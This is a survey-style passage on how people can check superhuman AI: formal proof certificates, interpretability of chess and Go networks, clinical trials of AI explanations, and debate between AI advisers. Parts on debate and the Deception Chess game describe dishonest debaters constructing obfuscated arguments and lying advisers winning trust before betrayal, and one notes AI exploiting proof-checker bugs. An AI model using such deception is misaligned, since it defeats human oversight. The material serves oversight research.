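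An AI-generated proof can also be both certified and understood. In early November 2026, the company Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture using a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. The theorem limits how much quantum computers can reduce the number of times they read their data. This proof also has a Lean certificate, which is valid whether or not anyone understands the proof. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, reported that month that experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

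### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate proves a formal statement, which may differ from the one people meant to prove. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses the type of natural numbers. That version compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

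An expert would spot that mistake in two lines of code, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. Sometimes the code proves a different theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it did.

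Programs that translate proofs into Lean can also leave gaps. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes an attempt to formalise an AI-made disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Lean's libraries lacked some of the necessary mathematics, so the automated system used placeholders that passed the checks but proved nothing. Park nevertheless wants AI systems to put the claims behind important decisions into a form that machines can check, and argues that this will increase the need for trained mathematicians.

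The checker may be faulty. In 2026 AI systems became good at finding bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's kernel. Some people worried that an AI system asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead, though Breitner had seen this only when somebody had asked the system to do so. Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it is consistent, meaning it can never accept a proof of a false statement.

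Claude wrote con-leche and its proof of consistency under Breitner's supervision, and con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Confidence in the Riemann proof does not depend only on Claude's work, because Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof and several checkers unrelated to Claude also accepted the Riemann proof. But people still have to trust that independent programs do not share a bug, and that the set theory behind con-leche's consistency proof is consistent.

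A certificate also covers only one answer. It doesn't show whether the next answer will be right or how the system found this one, though experts who can check the answer may no longer need to understand the system's reasoning.

### Tasks without certificates

A certificate requires a question that people can state exactly and rules from which the answer follows. Medical diagnosis has no such rules. Whether a mole is a melanoma depends on the tissue, and no calculation on a photograph can prove it. Nor can a calculation prove a patient's sex from an image of the retina, or the path a hurricane will take. Some programs can prove that a small change in brightness will never alter a classifier's answer, but not that the answer is correct. For these tasks, experts can only compare the system's answers with what turns out to be true.

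Chess and Go have exact rules, so certificates exist in principle. To prove that White can force checkmate in four moves, a program has to list a White move for every reply Black could make. If Black has 30 replies each time, the list covers up to $30^3$, or 27,000, sequences of replies, which a computer can check quickly. For a win that takes 40 moves, it would cover up to $30^{39}$, or about $4 \times 10^{57}$. A program can therefore certify a short combination in chess or the capture of a group in Go, but not the claim that an opening move is best. KataGo might not have lost its ring-shaped groups if it had to prove that a group was safe before relying on it, but it would rarely have finished such a proof in time to move.

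### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a theorem that seems to limit any AI system people hope to trust. They define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

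The theorem is that no system can have all three. The proof adapts arguments that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing made in the 1930s. Its simplest form concerns a system A that judges whether computer programs always finish running, and that always gives some response.

1. Write a program G that runs A on G's own code. If A answers that G finishes, G enters an endless loop. Otherwise G stops.
2. If A answered that G finishes, G would run forever and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer.
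3. Since A does not give this answer, G stops.

Anyone who trusts A can follow these steps and conclude that G finishes, but A can never output that conclusion. People can therefore solve a problem that A cannot, so A does not reason at human level.

The proof is correct, but its standard for "human level" is extremely strict, because a system falls short if it fails on a single problem. People fail in the same way. For example, someone who never says anything false must stay silent when asked to answer yes or no to "Will you answer no?", because both answers would be false. A bystander who trusts them can work out that the correct answer is no, but this does not make the bystander better at reasoning.

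The result also depends heavily on the definition of trust, which lets people assume that A is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan do not require them to have proved it. Without that assumption, people can prove only that G finishes *if* A is accurate, and the theorem does not rule out A proving that too. If people trust A only because it has passed many tests, their conclusion about G is no more certain than those tests.

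Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to systems that give probabilities. Even if A's probabilities only have to be within 0.25 of the truth, A always abstains on some program that provably finishes at least 99% of the time. They acknowledge that these results all concern the worst case, and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

The theorem therefore has little bearing on superhuman single-task systems. A retinal photograph or a Go position cannot contain a copy of the system judging it, and nobody requires KataGo to solve every problem that a person can. The theorem also does not rule out using certificates from an AI system that reasons at human level, because people who check every proof need not assume the system is accurate. They do have to trust the checker, but it only has to recognise valid proofs, not find them.

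## Whether an explanation matches what the network computes

Most tasks have no certificates, so an expert who wants more than a good test record needs an explanation of how the network reaches its answers. Experts can judge whether the explanation is plausible, but researchers have to compare it with the network to find out whether it is faithful.

### Heat maps that survive scrambled weights

One simple check is to break the network and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this with several methods of making heat maps, also called saliency maps. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A scrambled network can't recognise anything, so a map that explained the original network's answer should change. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation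 and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps throughout. Their maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture and needs no training.

The simplest kind of map, the gradient, did change. It shows how much the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. Some popular methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's own value. In a toy classifier with two pixels, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$ and the product is $(w_1x_1, w_2x_2)$. If the second pixel is black, so that $x_2 = 0$, the product is zero there whatever the weights are. A map of this kind can therefore keep the outline of an object after the network has lost all ability to recognise it. Adebayo and colleagues found that scrambling disrupted the signs in these maps, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, but a person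 could still make out a bird.

They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new pictures, yet some of their maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Such maps seem especially likely to mislead on retinal photographs, because the blood vessels and the optic disc have clear edges. A map that only traced edges would highlight both in any photograph, and an ophthalmologist might conclude that the network had used them.

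*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of such a test depends partly on the task. It describes tasks on which Guided Backpropagation does as well as the gradient under a modified version of the test, so failing the original test may not rule out a method for every purpose. Researchers still use the test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but passing it shows only that the map depends on the weights, and such a map can still mislead.

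### Reading chess concepts from AlphaZero

A probe tests for a concept the researcher chooses in advance, which makes it more specific than a heat map. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kramnik and colleagues used probes to test which human concepts the network had learned from self-play. The concepts included the terms of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as king safety and mobility, and 116 narrower features, such as whether a player has both bishops. A program can calculate all of these from the board, so nobody had to label positions by hand.

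They ran positions from human games through the network and recorded the 16,384 numbers that each of its 20 layers produced. For each concept and layer, they then looked for the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w \cdot z_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\|w\|_1 + |b|\right)$$

where $z_n$ is the layer's activity in position $n$ and $c_n$ is the true value of the concept. As with Schut and colleagues' concept vectors, the second term keeps most of the weights at zero. This matters because a more powerful probe could work out the concept for itself. They fitted probes for numerical concepts on 100,000 positions and scored them on 30,000 others with

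$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (c_n - \hat{c}_n)^2}{\sum_n (c_n - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $\hat{c}_n$ is the probe's estimate and $\bar{c}$ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts they rescaled accuracy in the same way, so that 90% correct answers give 0.8.

They repeated this at many points in a training run of a million steps. Stockfish's overall score was almost unreadable at first. Its $r^2$ began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, passed 0.75 at the tenth layer by 64,000, and levelled off at about 128,000. Many other concepts started to become readable at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave very similar results. Checkmate threats by the opponent became steadily easier to read from the first layer to the last, which suggests that the network computes some of the opponent's possible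 moves before any search begins. Some concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, were hard to read at every layer.

Kramnik, a former world champion, provided a partly independent check. Before seeing these results, he studied random samples of 100 games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 because it better understood what the pieces are worth, and that the version from 64,000 steps had mainly improved in king safety. The researchers separately tried to predict the network's value estimates from human concepts. Material began to matter in these predictions at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 and later. Kramnik's account is only one expert's reading of a few hundred games, but it suggests that the network's play changed roughly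 as this analysis would predict.

### Why a network may not use a concept that a probe can read

Every fact about a chess position follows from the board, which is the network's input, so a probe can show only that a concept is easy to read from a layer's activity. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the raw input. The number of pieces each player had was trivial to read from that input, so finding it inside the network is no evidence that the network computed anything.

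A network may compute a concept without using it to choose a move. Suppose a layer contains two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the output is $3a + 0b$. If $b$ measures king safety, a probe will predict king safety perfectly from the layer, although changing $b$ never changes the output. If the layer doesn't contain $b$ but $a$ tends to be high when the king is safe, a probe may still do well by using $a$. Testing the probe on new positions doesn't expose this error if $a$ and king safety are also correlated in those positions.

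In the trained AlphaZero network, the probes' scores for threats and for the difference in piece counts peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. The later layers may have used this information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a simple probe can't read, and we can't determine which from the scores.

The choice of examples also affects the score. McGrath and colleagues imagine a network that signals that a queen is in danger through activity at the queen's square. A probe limited to a few squares would be fitted to those where queens are most often in danger in its training positions. It would miss threats to queens on other squares and get a mediocre score, even though the network had all the information.

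*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines a language model that chose moves from board positions, and reports a direction in its middle layers that tracked the turn. Pushing the model's activity along this direction did not change its moves, while random pushes of the same size disrupted them. The model apparently did not use this direction to choose its moves, even though the turn could be read from it.

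### Changing the internal activity

That experiment is an example of an intervention, which gives stronger evidence than a probe. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes association, which is what a probe measures, from intervention, which it writes as

$$p(y \mid do(h = h'))$$

A researcher can test an explanation of a network by setting the internal activity $h$ to a new value $h'$ and measuring the probability of an output $y$. The explanation implies which changes to the activity should alter the output, and in what direction, so the test can prove it wrong. Schut and colleagues ran tests of this kind when they strengthened labelled concepts inside AlphaZero.

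*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* also shows how to make an intervention convincing. The researchers built 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves, then copied the model's activity from one board to the other at the position where it gives its answer. At layer 25 of 28, the model switched to the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 when nothing was copied. Activity from an unrelated board changed the prediction in only 12, so the effect did not come from general disruption. Copying at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect. The experiment showed where the model turns a board into a move, but not what the copied activity means.

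An intervention can still mislead. If a network stores the same information in several places, removing one copy may not change the output, even though the network uses it. An intervention can also push the activity to values that never occur in real games, and the output may then change for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

### Look-ahead in Leela's network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, is the best-known use of interventions on a strong game-playing network. It tests whether Leela's policy network looks ahead to future moves or relies only on the general appearance of the current position. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights. It keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change the numbers for one square at a time.

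"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts with 900,000 chess puzzles that each have a single winning line. It keeps the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of Leela did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its internal activity at h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though neither the knight nor the pawn goes there.

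1. They made many small changes to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, and chose one that greatly affected Leela's output but hardly affected the weaker network's. This favoured changes whose importance only a deeper analysis would reveal.
2. They used activation patching to replace the activity on one square in one layer with the activity from the altered position.
3. They measured how far this reduced the log-odds of the right move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that Leela gives it.

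In layer 10, replacing the activity on the square of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing it on the most influential of the other 61 squares, not counting the altered square and the square of the first move, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues then looked for the path the information takes. Leela has 360 attention heads, which move information between squares. One head in layer 12 often moved information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. About 1.5 million numbers in the network each control one transfer between squares, and they set only the number for this transfer to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the right move by over 1.5, a much larger effect than setting the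 head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together. A probe could also identify the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of Leela with random weights.

These results are strong evidence because three methods agree and the interventions were very narrow. But they apply only to difficult puzzles that Leela solved. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the collection they were selected from. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply landed on a different square. The researchers also did not work out the procedure Leela uses to look ahead.

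*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, by Diogo Cruz, extends the work to longer lines. Cruz found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the probe's accuracy there was low. In 609 puzzles with two good continuations, disturbing the activity for a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other, as expected if it weighs both. The results varied widely with the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square of the first move, and in some other types no single head mattered much. Cruz could not determine whether Leela plans or matches very sophisticated patterns.

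A network can also rely on different layers at different settings. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studies Maia-3, a network that imitates human players of different strengths. Maia-3 relies on deeper layers when it imitates stronger players, although its weights stay the same. An explanation checked at one setting may therefore be wrong at another.

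### When Leela finds the right move and plays another

A correct account of one mechanism may still give the wrong prediction of what the network will do. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer, but the final layers replaced it with another. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. A prediction that Leela would play the winning move whenever a layer ranked it first would have been wrong for about 27% of the puzzles in these two groups.

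The look-ahead mechanism seemed to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could still decode the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and interventions on that move's square had similar but smaller effects. The network's value estimate was higher for the position after the right move in 97% of cases. But 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead.

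Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela's last layers favour safe play too strongly. To test this, they shifted the activity in layer 13 so that Leela put less weight on the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%: it solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved. Random shifts had much less effect.

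This supports the explanation but does not confirm it. The same shift also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it must do more than stop the last layers from overriding a move that an earlier layer found. It may simply make Leela more aggressive, which helps in puzzles because the answer is often a sacrifice. The full program recovers the forgotten moves if it has enough time to search, so the fault matters less in real play than when the network chooses moves without search.

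### How much of a network researchers have explained

Look-ahead is one mechanism among many, and researchers have begun to break down whole networks. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for a newer and stronger Leela network. Each of the network's 15 layers has an attention part and a part that processes each square separately. The researchers trained a substitute for each of these 30 parts. Each substitute has 16,384 features, only 30 of which are active on any square. Ideally, each feature stands for one idea, such as an enemy knight.

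In one position the researchers examined in detail, White can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred another. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When the researchers copied its activity onto h7, as if a rook defended the pawn, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%, as their explanation predicted. They also found that White's own pawn on g2 was lowering the probability of the queen move. The probability rose to 91.7% when they removed that pawn from the board, and to 90.6% when they switched off the feature that detects it.

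The close match between those two figures is good evidence that the network uses the pawn feature. The researchers' explanation for its effect, that the network overrates its defensive duties, has weaker support, because interventions on the steps between the pawn and the final choice moved probabilities by only two to four percentage points. The position also illustrates how a network can store information in several places. Blocking three features that carry the bishop's control of h7 lowered the probability of checkmate only from 28.8% to 23.4%. The probability fell to 0.7% when the researchers subtracted twice the features' normal contribution, but that may have put the network in a state that no real position would produce.

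The substitutes give a rough idea of how much remains unexplained. Each one reproduces more than 60% of the variation in the output of the part it replaces, but this doesn't measure whether anyone knows what its features mean. The substitutes have 491,520 features (15 × 2 × 16,384), and the main list of features that Lin and colleagues tested against explicit chess rules has 21 entries, or about one in 23,000. Some of those features only partly matched their rules. For example, the feature for a check that costs the player a rook or queen matched its rule 71.5% of the time it was active, but was active in only 11.6% of the cases the rule covers.

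*Chessformer* (2026) extracts 8,192 features from Maia-3 and labels the first 20 from each layer. Most of these look meaningful, but this is weaker evidence than an intervention would provide. Allowing for features that researchers have understood but not listed, researchers have probably named and confirmed by intervention well below 1% of the features in any superhuman network. This is only a rough estimate, because some features matter far more than others and a network has no natural unit of explanation. AlphaZero's $r^2$ of 0.75 is the share of the variation in *Stockfish's* score that a probe can recover from AlphaZero's network, not the share of the network that researchers have explained.

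Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*) complain that the field lacks agreed standards and clear signals of success. They propose judging an explanation by whether it leads to a useful decision that people would not otherwise have made. Sandmann and colleagues' adjustment to Leela comes close to this standard because it improved the network's results on puzzles. But an adjustment can work for a reason other than the one its inventors give, so a useful explanation still has to be tested for truth.

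Researchers have explained less of the Go networks. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) compares the internal activity of two Go networks with the terms people used in comments on 10,000 games. Like a probe, this comparison can show only association. Zhou and colleagues extracted patterns, most of them involving many stones at once, from KataGo by changing the board rather than the network's internal activity. The patterns therefore describe what the value network responds to, but not how it computes the response.

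KataGo's flaw would be a good subject for an intervention. Wang and colleagues' two nearly identical boards, one with a complete ring and one with a broken one, produce very different activity in a few parts of the 26th layer. Researchers could copy that activity from the broken ring to the complete one and see whether KataGo then evaluates the group correctly. If it did, they would know roughly where the mistake enters the evaluation. To confirm David Wu's explanation that KataGo counts the same liberties repeatedly, they would also have to find the activity that represents the count and show that lowering it makes KataGo defend the ring.

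## Whether explanations and AI advisers help people catch errors

Even a faithful explanation is of little use to experts unless it helps them notice when the system is wrong. Researchers have tested this by showing people a system's answers along with aids such as a heat map, a written explanation or a second AI system's arguments, and then checking which answers people accept.

A rise in people's overall accuracy is poor evidence that they are catching errors. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time. Suppose the system is right in a share $a$ of cases, and people keep a share $r$ of its right answers and correct a share $w$ of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is then

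$$ar + (1-a)w$$

People who use an AI adviser do better than the system alone only if they correct more of its answers than they spoil. This condition is $(1-a)w > a(1-r)$, where $a$ is the share of answers the system gets right, $w$ is the share of its wrong answers that people correct, and $r$ is the share of its right answers that they accept. If $a$ is 0.95, rejecting 1% of the right answers cancels out the benefit of correcting 19% of the wrong ones. A useful trial therefore has to include cases in which the system is wrong and report them separately.

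### Explanations for clinicians

Jabbour and colleagues did this in a randomised trial that they published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states and gave them written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients who had suddenly developed severe breathing problems. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. Without AI, they were 73.0% accurate. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image explanations of the predictions. Their accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

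| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost with the biased model. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the explanations may have had no effect or may have recovered more than half of the loss.

The explanations did contain the evidence that clinicians needed. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The dermatologists in DeGrave and colleagues' audit noticed features of this kind, but looking for them was their only task, while the clinicians had to diagnose a patient.

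Heat maps have also added little in cases where the AI was helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review judged only eight of its 51 studies to have a low risk of bias. One of the eight found that people understood and trusted counterfactual images more than two other kinds of explanation, though more trust is an improvement only if people trust the right answers.

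Written explanations can make this problem worse. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person saw twelve photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and some also saw a heat map, similar photographs, or an explanation written by the language model GPT-4V.

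With the AI's help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, below the 83.3% that people would have reached by accepting every prediction. The written explanations produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, by making people follow the AI more closely. They raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone, but lowered it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong, compared with 14.6.

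The explanations therefore helped overall only because the AI was usually right. They added 4.8 points when it was right and subtracted another 6.5 when it was wrong. If people reacted in the same way to a less accurate AI, the two effects would cancel when $4.8a = 6.5(1-a)$, where $a$ is the AI's accuracy, or at about 58%. Below that, people would do better without the explanations.

GPT-4V wrote each explanation to fit the classifier's answer, without information about how the classifier reached it. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. The explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match, which is a textbook sign of melanoma. Explanations like this seldom included invented features. They mostly applied real criteria to features that were only partly present or hard to see, which makes the explanations difficult for a beginner to reject.

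Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong AI predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected the physicians. That may be partly true, since 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more. But the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong predictions could not have lowered their accuracy much. With AI, their first choice was right about 33% of the time, though the AI was right in about 79% of cases, so they left much of its correct advice unused.

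The timing of an explanation may matter too. When physicians saw the AI's written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. This works only if clinicians can make a useful judgement without the AI, and ophthalmologists can only guess a patient's sex from a retinal photograph.

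### A structured search for faults

People may find more faults when they are asked to look for them and given a procedure to follow. In *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested this with a procedure based on the after-action review, which the US Army developed for discussing what happened in an exercise and why. They recruited 65 people who had played strategy games but never studied AI, and showed them an AI agent losing a simplified version of StarCraft II.

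The game paused at two decisions, and everyone saw the same part of the agent's search tree as an explanation of each. This part of the tree included the actions the agent had considered, the positions it predicted and its estimated chances of winning. There were ten known faults in what was shown, such as a prediction that a building would produce two soldiers in a round when the rules allow one.

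One group could explore the explanation however they liked. The other group had to say what the agent had done, why they thought it did that, and what they would change. They then worked through the explanation one row at a time, answering the same questions about each problem they found, and could label it.

| | Free exploration | Structured review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 6.3 | 13.2 |
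| Share of the ten faults found | 8% | 23% |
| Share of reports that identified a fault | 12% | 18% |

The odds of finding any particular fault were about six times as high with the structured review. Alan Fern, who led the wider project, says in Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* that good tools are "only part of the story". The comparison doesn't show which part of the procedure helped, and people who followed it also spent longer on the task. They still missed more than three-quarters of the faults. Their job was also easier than most auditors', because the researchers had exaggerated some faults to make them noticeable and participants knew that the agent would lose.

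The result is still encouraging for experts who are weaker than the system they examine, because nobody had to play better than the agent to find these faults. In one case, the agent estimated its chance of winning at above 99% after one action and 0.1% after an almost identical one. KataGo's evaluations of two nearly identical ring positions conflict in the same way. A Go player could notice this without knowing the best move, provided someone put the two positions side by side.

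### Putting an engine's strategy into words

Reading a search tree is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to summarise one. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, did this for Stockfish:

1. For each chess puzzle, Stockfish finds its best move, the opponent's three best replies and its own best answer to each, and continues to the end of the puzzle.
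2. A language model turns this tree of moves into a written plan.
3. A player reads the plan and plays out the puzzle, and Stockfish evaluates the final position.

They convert Stockfish's evaluation $c$, in hundredths of a pawn, into an estimated chance of winning:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.00368c}}$$

An advantage of one pawn ($c = 100$) gives 0.59. In the harder version of the test, the testers try three replies at each of the opponent's turns, see how the player responds to each, and continue with the reply the player handled worst. A plan that covers only the expected moves will score badly on this version.

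Thirty university students played puzzles from a chess book with no plan, with the book's own solution, or with a plan by the language model o3:

| | Opponent plays the best reply | Opponent tries three replies |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Solution from the book | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| Plan from the language model | 0.604 | 0.513 |
| Stockfish | 0.722 | 0.722 |

The language model's plans closed 56% of the gap between the students and Stockfish when the opponent played as expected, but only 27% when the opponent played other moves. The model's plans may be better than the book's at describing the main line and worse at preparing a player for unexpected moves. The differences between the model's plans and the book's are small compared with the variation among players, so a larger study is needed to test this.

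Cui and colleagues call a plan faithful if a player can use it to recover the engine's moves. This is a sensible test of whether the plan describes what Stockfish would do, but not of the reasons given for the moves. Some of the plan's content may not come from the engine. When o3 received only a puzzle's themes, such as "fork", it sometimes suggested specific moves from its own knowledge of chess. Like the AlphaZero experiment with grandmasters, the test also uses the engine's evaluations to score players, so players who repeat its mistakes would score well.

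### Explanations in conversation

Unlike a written plan, a conversation can respond to a reader's misunderstandings. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should actively teach people about itself over many turns. It would keep track of what the user knows and adapt its explanations to help the user understand the model better. One imagined example extends the experiment in which grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts. A version of AlphaZero built on a language model would question a player to find out what they already understood, then design puzzles just beyond that level.

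Kim and colleagues propose this without an experiment, and they say it would be hard to evaluate because each user's replies change the explanation, so no two people receive the same one. They suggest measuring practical results, such as whether users debug a model faster, and using language models as stand-ins for people where appropriate. Cui and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about stand-ins, because in the harder version of their test, people gained more from the book's solutions, while o3 gained more from plans it had written itself.

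Kim and colleagues suggest checking whether the model's words are true by questioning it while researchers change its internal activity, as they already do to test faithfulness. They accept that conversation alone depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behavior, so they consider other methods better for high-stakes uses.

The proposal is also a poor fit for most superhuman single-task systems, because KataGo and the retinal classifiers don't produce language. A separate language model would have to put their outputs into words, and it can learn to produce the statements a professional would expect. The question-answering versions of the Go challenge have the same problem.

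### Debate

An expert who can't check an adviser's claims alone might manage it with help from a second adviser who tries to prove the first one wrong. *AI safety via debate* (2018) turned this idea into a game for training AI systems. Two systems answer the same question and then take turns making statements, and a human judge decides which one wins. Training rewards each system for winning. After training, people can ask for an answer without running a debate.

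The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, neither system can gain by switching from honesty to lying, because its opponent would expose the lie.

For example, suppose a column contains 1,024 numbers and a dishonest debater gives a false total. The honest debater asks for the totals of the two halves. If these add up to the false total, at least one of them must also be false. The honest debater picks a half with a false total and asks the liar to divide it again. After ten rounds only one number is left, and the judge can compare the liar's figure for it with the entry in the column. The judge has checked one entry and a few small additions instead of adding up the whole column.

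Chess works in a similar way. A full proof that White can force checkmate in four moves may have to cover 27,000 sequences of replies by Black. In a debate, the adviser who claims the checkmate plays White and the critic plays Black, so the judge has to follow only seven moves, four by White and three by Black. If the claim is true, the adviser has a good answer to whatever the critic tries; otherwise, the critic has an escape. The judge needs to know only the rules, but the critic has to be good enough to find the escape.

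### When a lie is easier to defend

The method fails if the honest debater knows that an answer is wrong but can't find the mistake. In the sum, a debater who knew only that the total was false might have to guess which half to question in each round. With one false half per round, all ten guesses would be right, and so lead to the false entry, in about one debate in 1,024. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can deliberately construct a long argument whose flaw the opponent has no efficient way to find. An argument for a Go opening could have this form if it depended on hundreds of small, plausible judgements about positions.

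A critic may also share the adviser's blind spot. If one copy of KataGo wrongly rated a ring of stones as safe, another copy would probably make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo. It was far weaker at Go but a much better critic than a second copy would be, because it had learned to find KataGo's mistakes.

For some questions, the judge also can't check any small step that would settle the answer. Two advisers arguing over whether a photographed retina belonged to a man could point to the length of its blood vessels. An ophthalmologist could confirm the length, but that would favour one answer only slightly, and nothing else in the photograph would settle the question.

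Under the original debate proposal, judges should automatically vote against any debater they catch lying. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) dropped this rule, partly because judges can't always tell when a debater has lied.

### Deception chess

*Deception Chess* describes a small game among amateur chess players that shows how lying advisers can affect a weaker player. A player called Alex faced a computer opponent with help from three stronger players. Alex knew that one adviser was honest and the other two wanted Alex to lose, but not which was which. All four discussed the moves online for about two and a half hours.

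Alex won, but thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar, who used the name aphyer, had given mostly good advice to build trust and planned to betray Alex later, but the computer's position collapsed first.

Alex compared the suggested moves, avoided any that looked risky and took agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign that a move was good, without trying to work out who was lying. Alex recognised many of the suggested moves as good but would not have found them alone. Judging a move was therefore easier than finding one, at least at this level.

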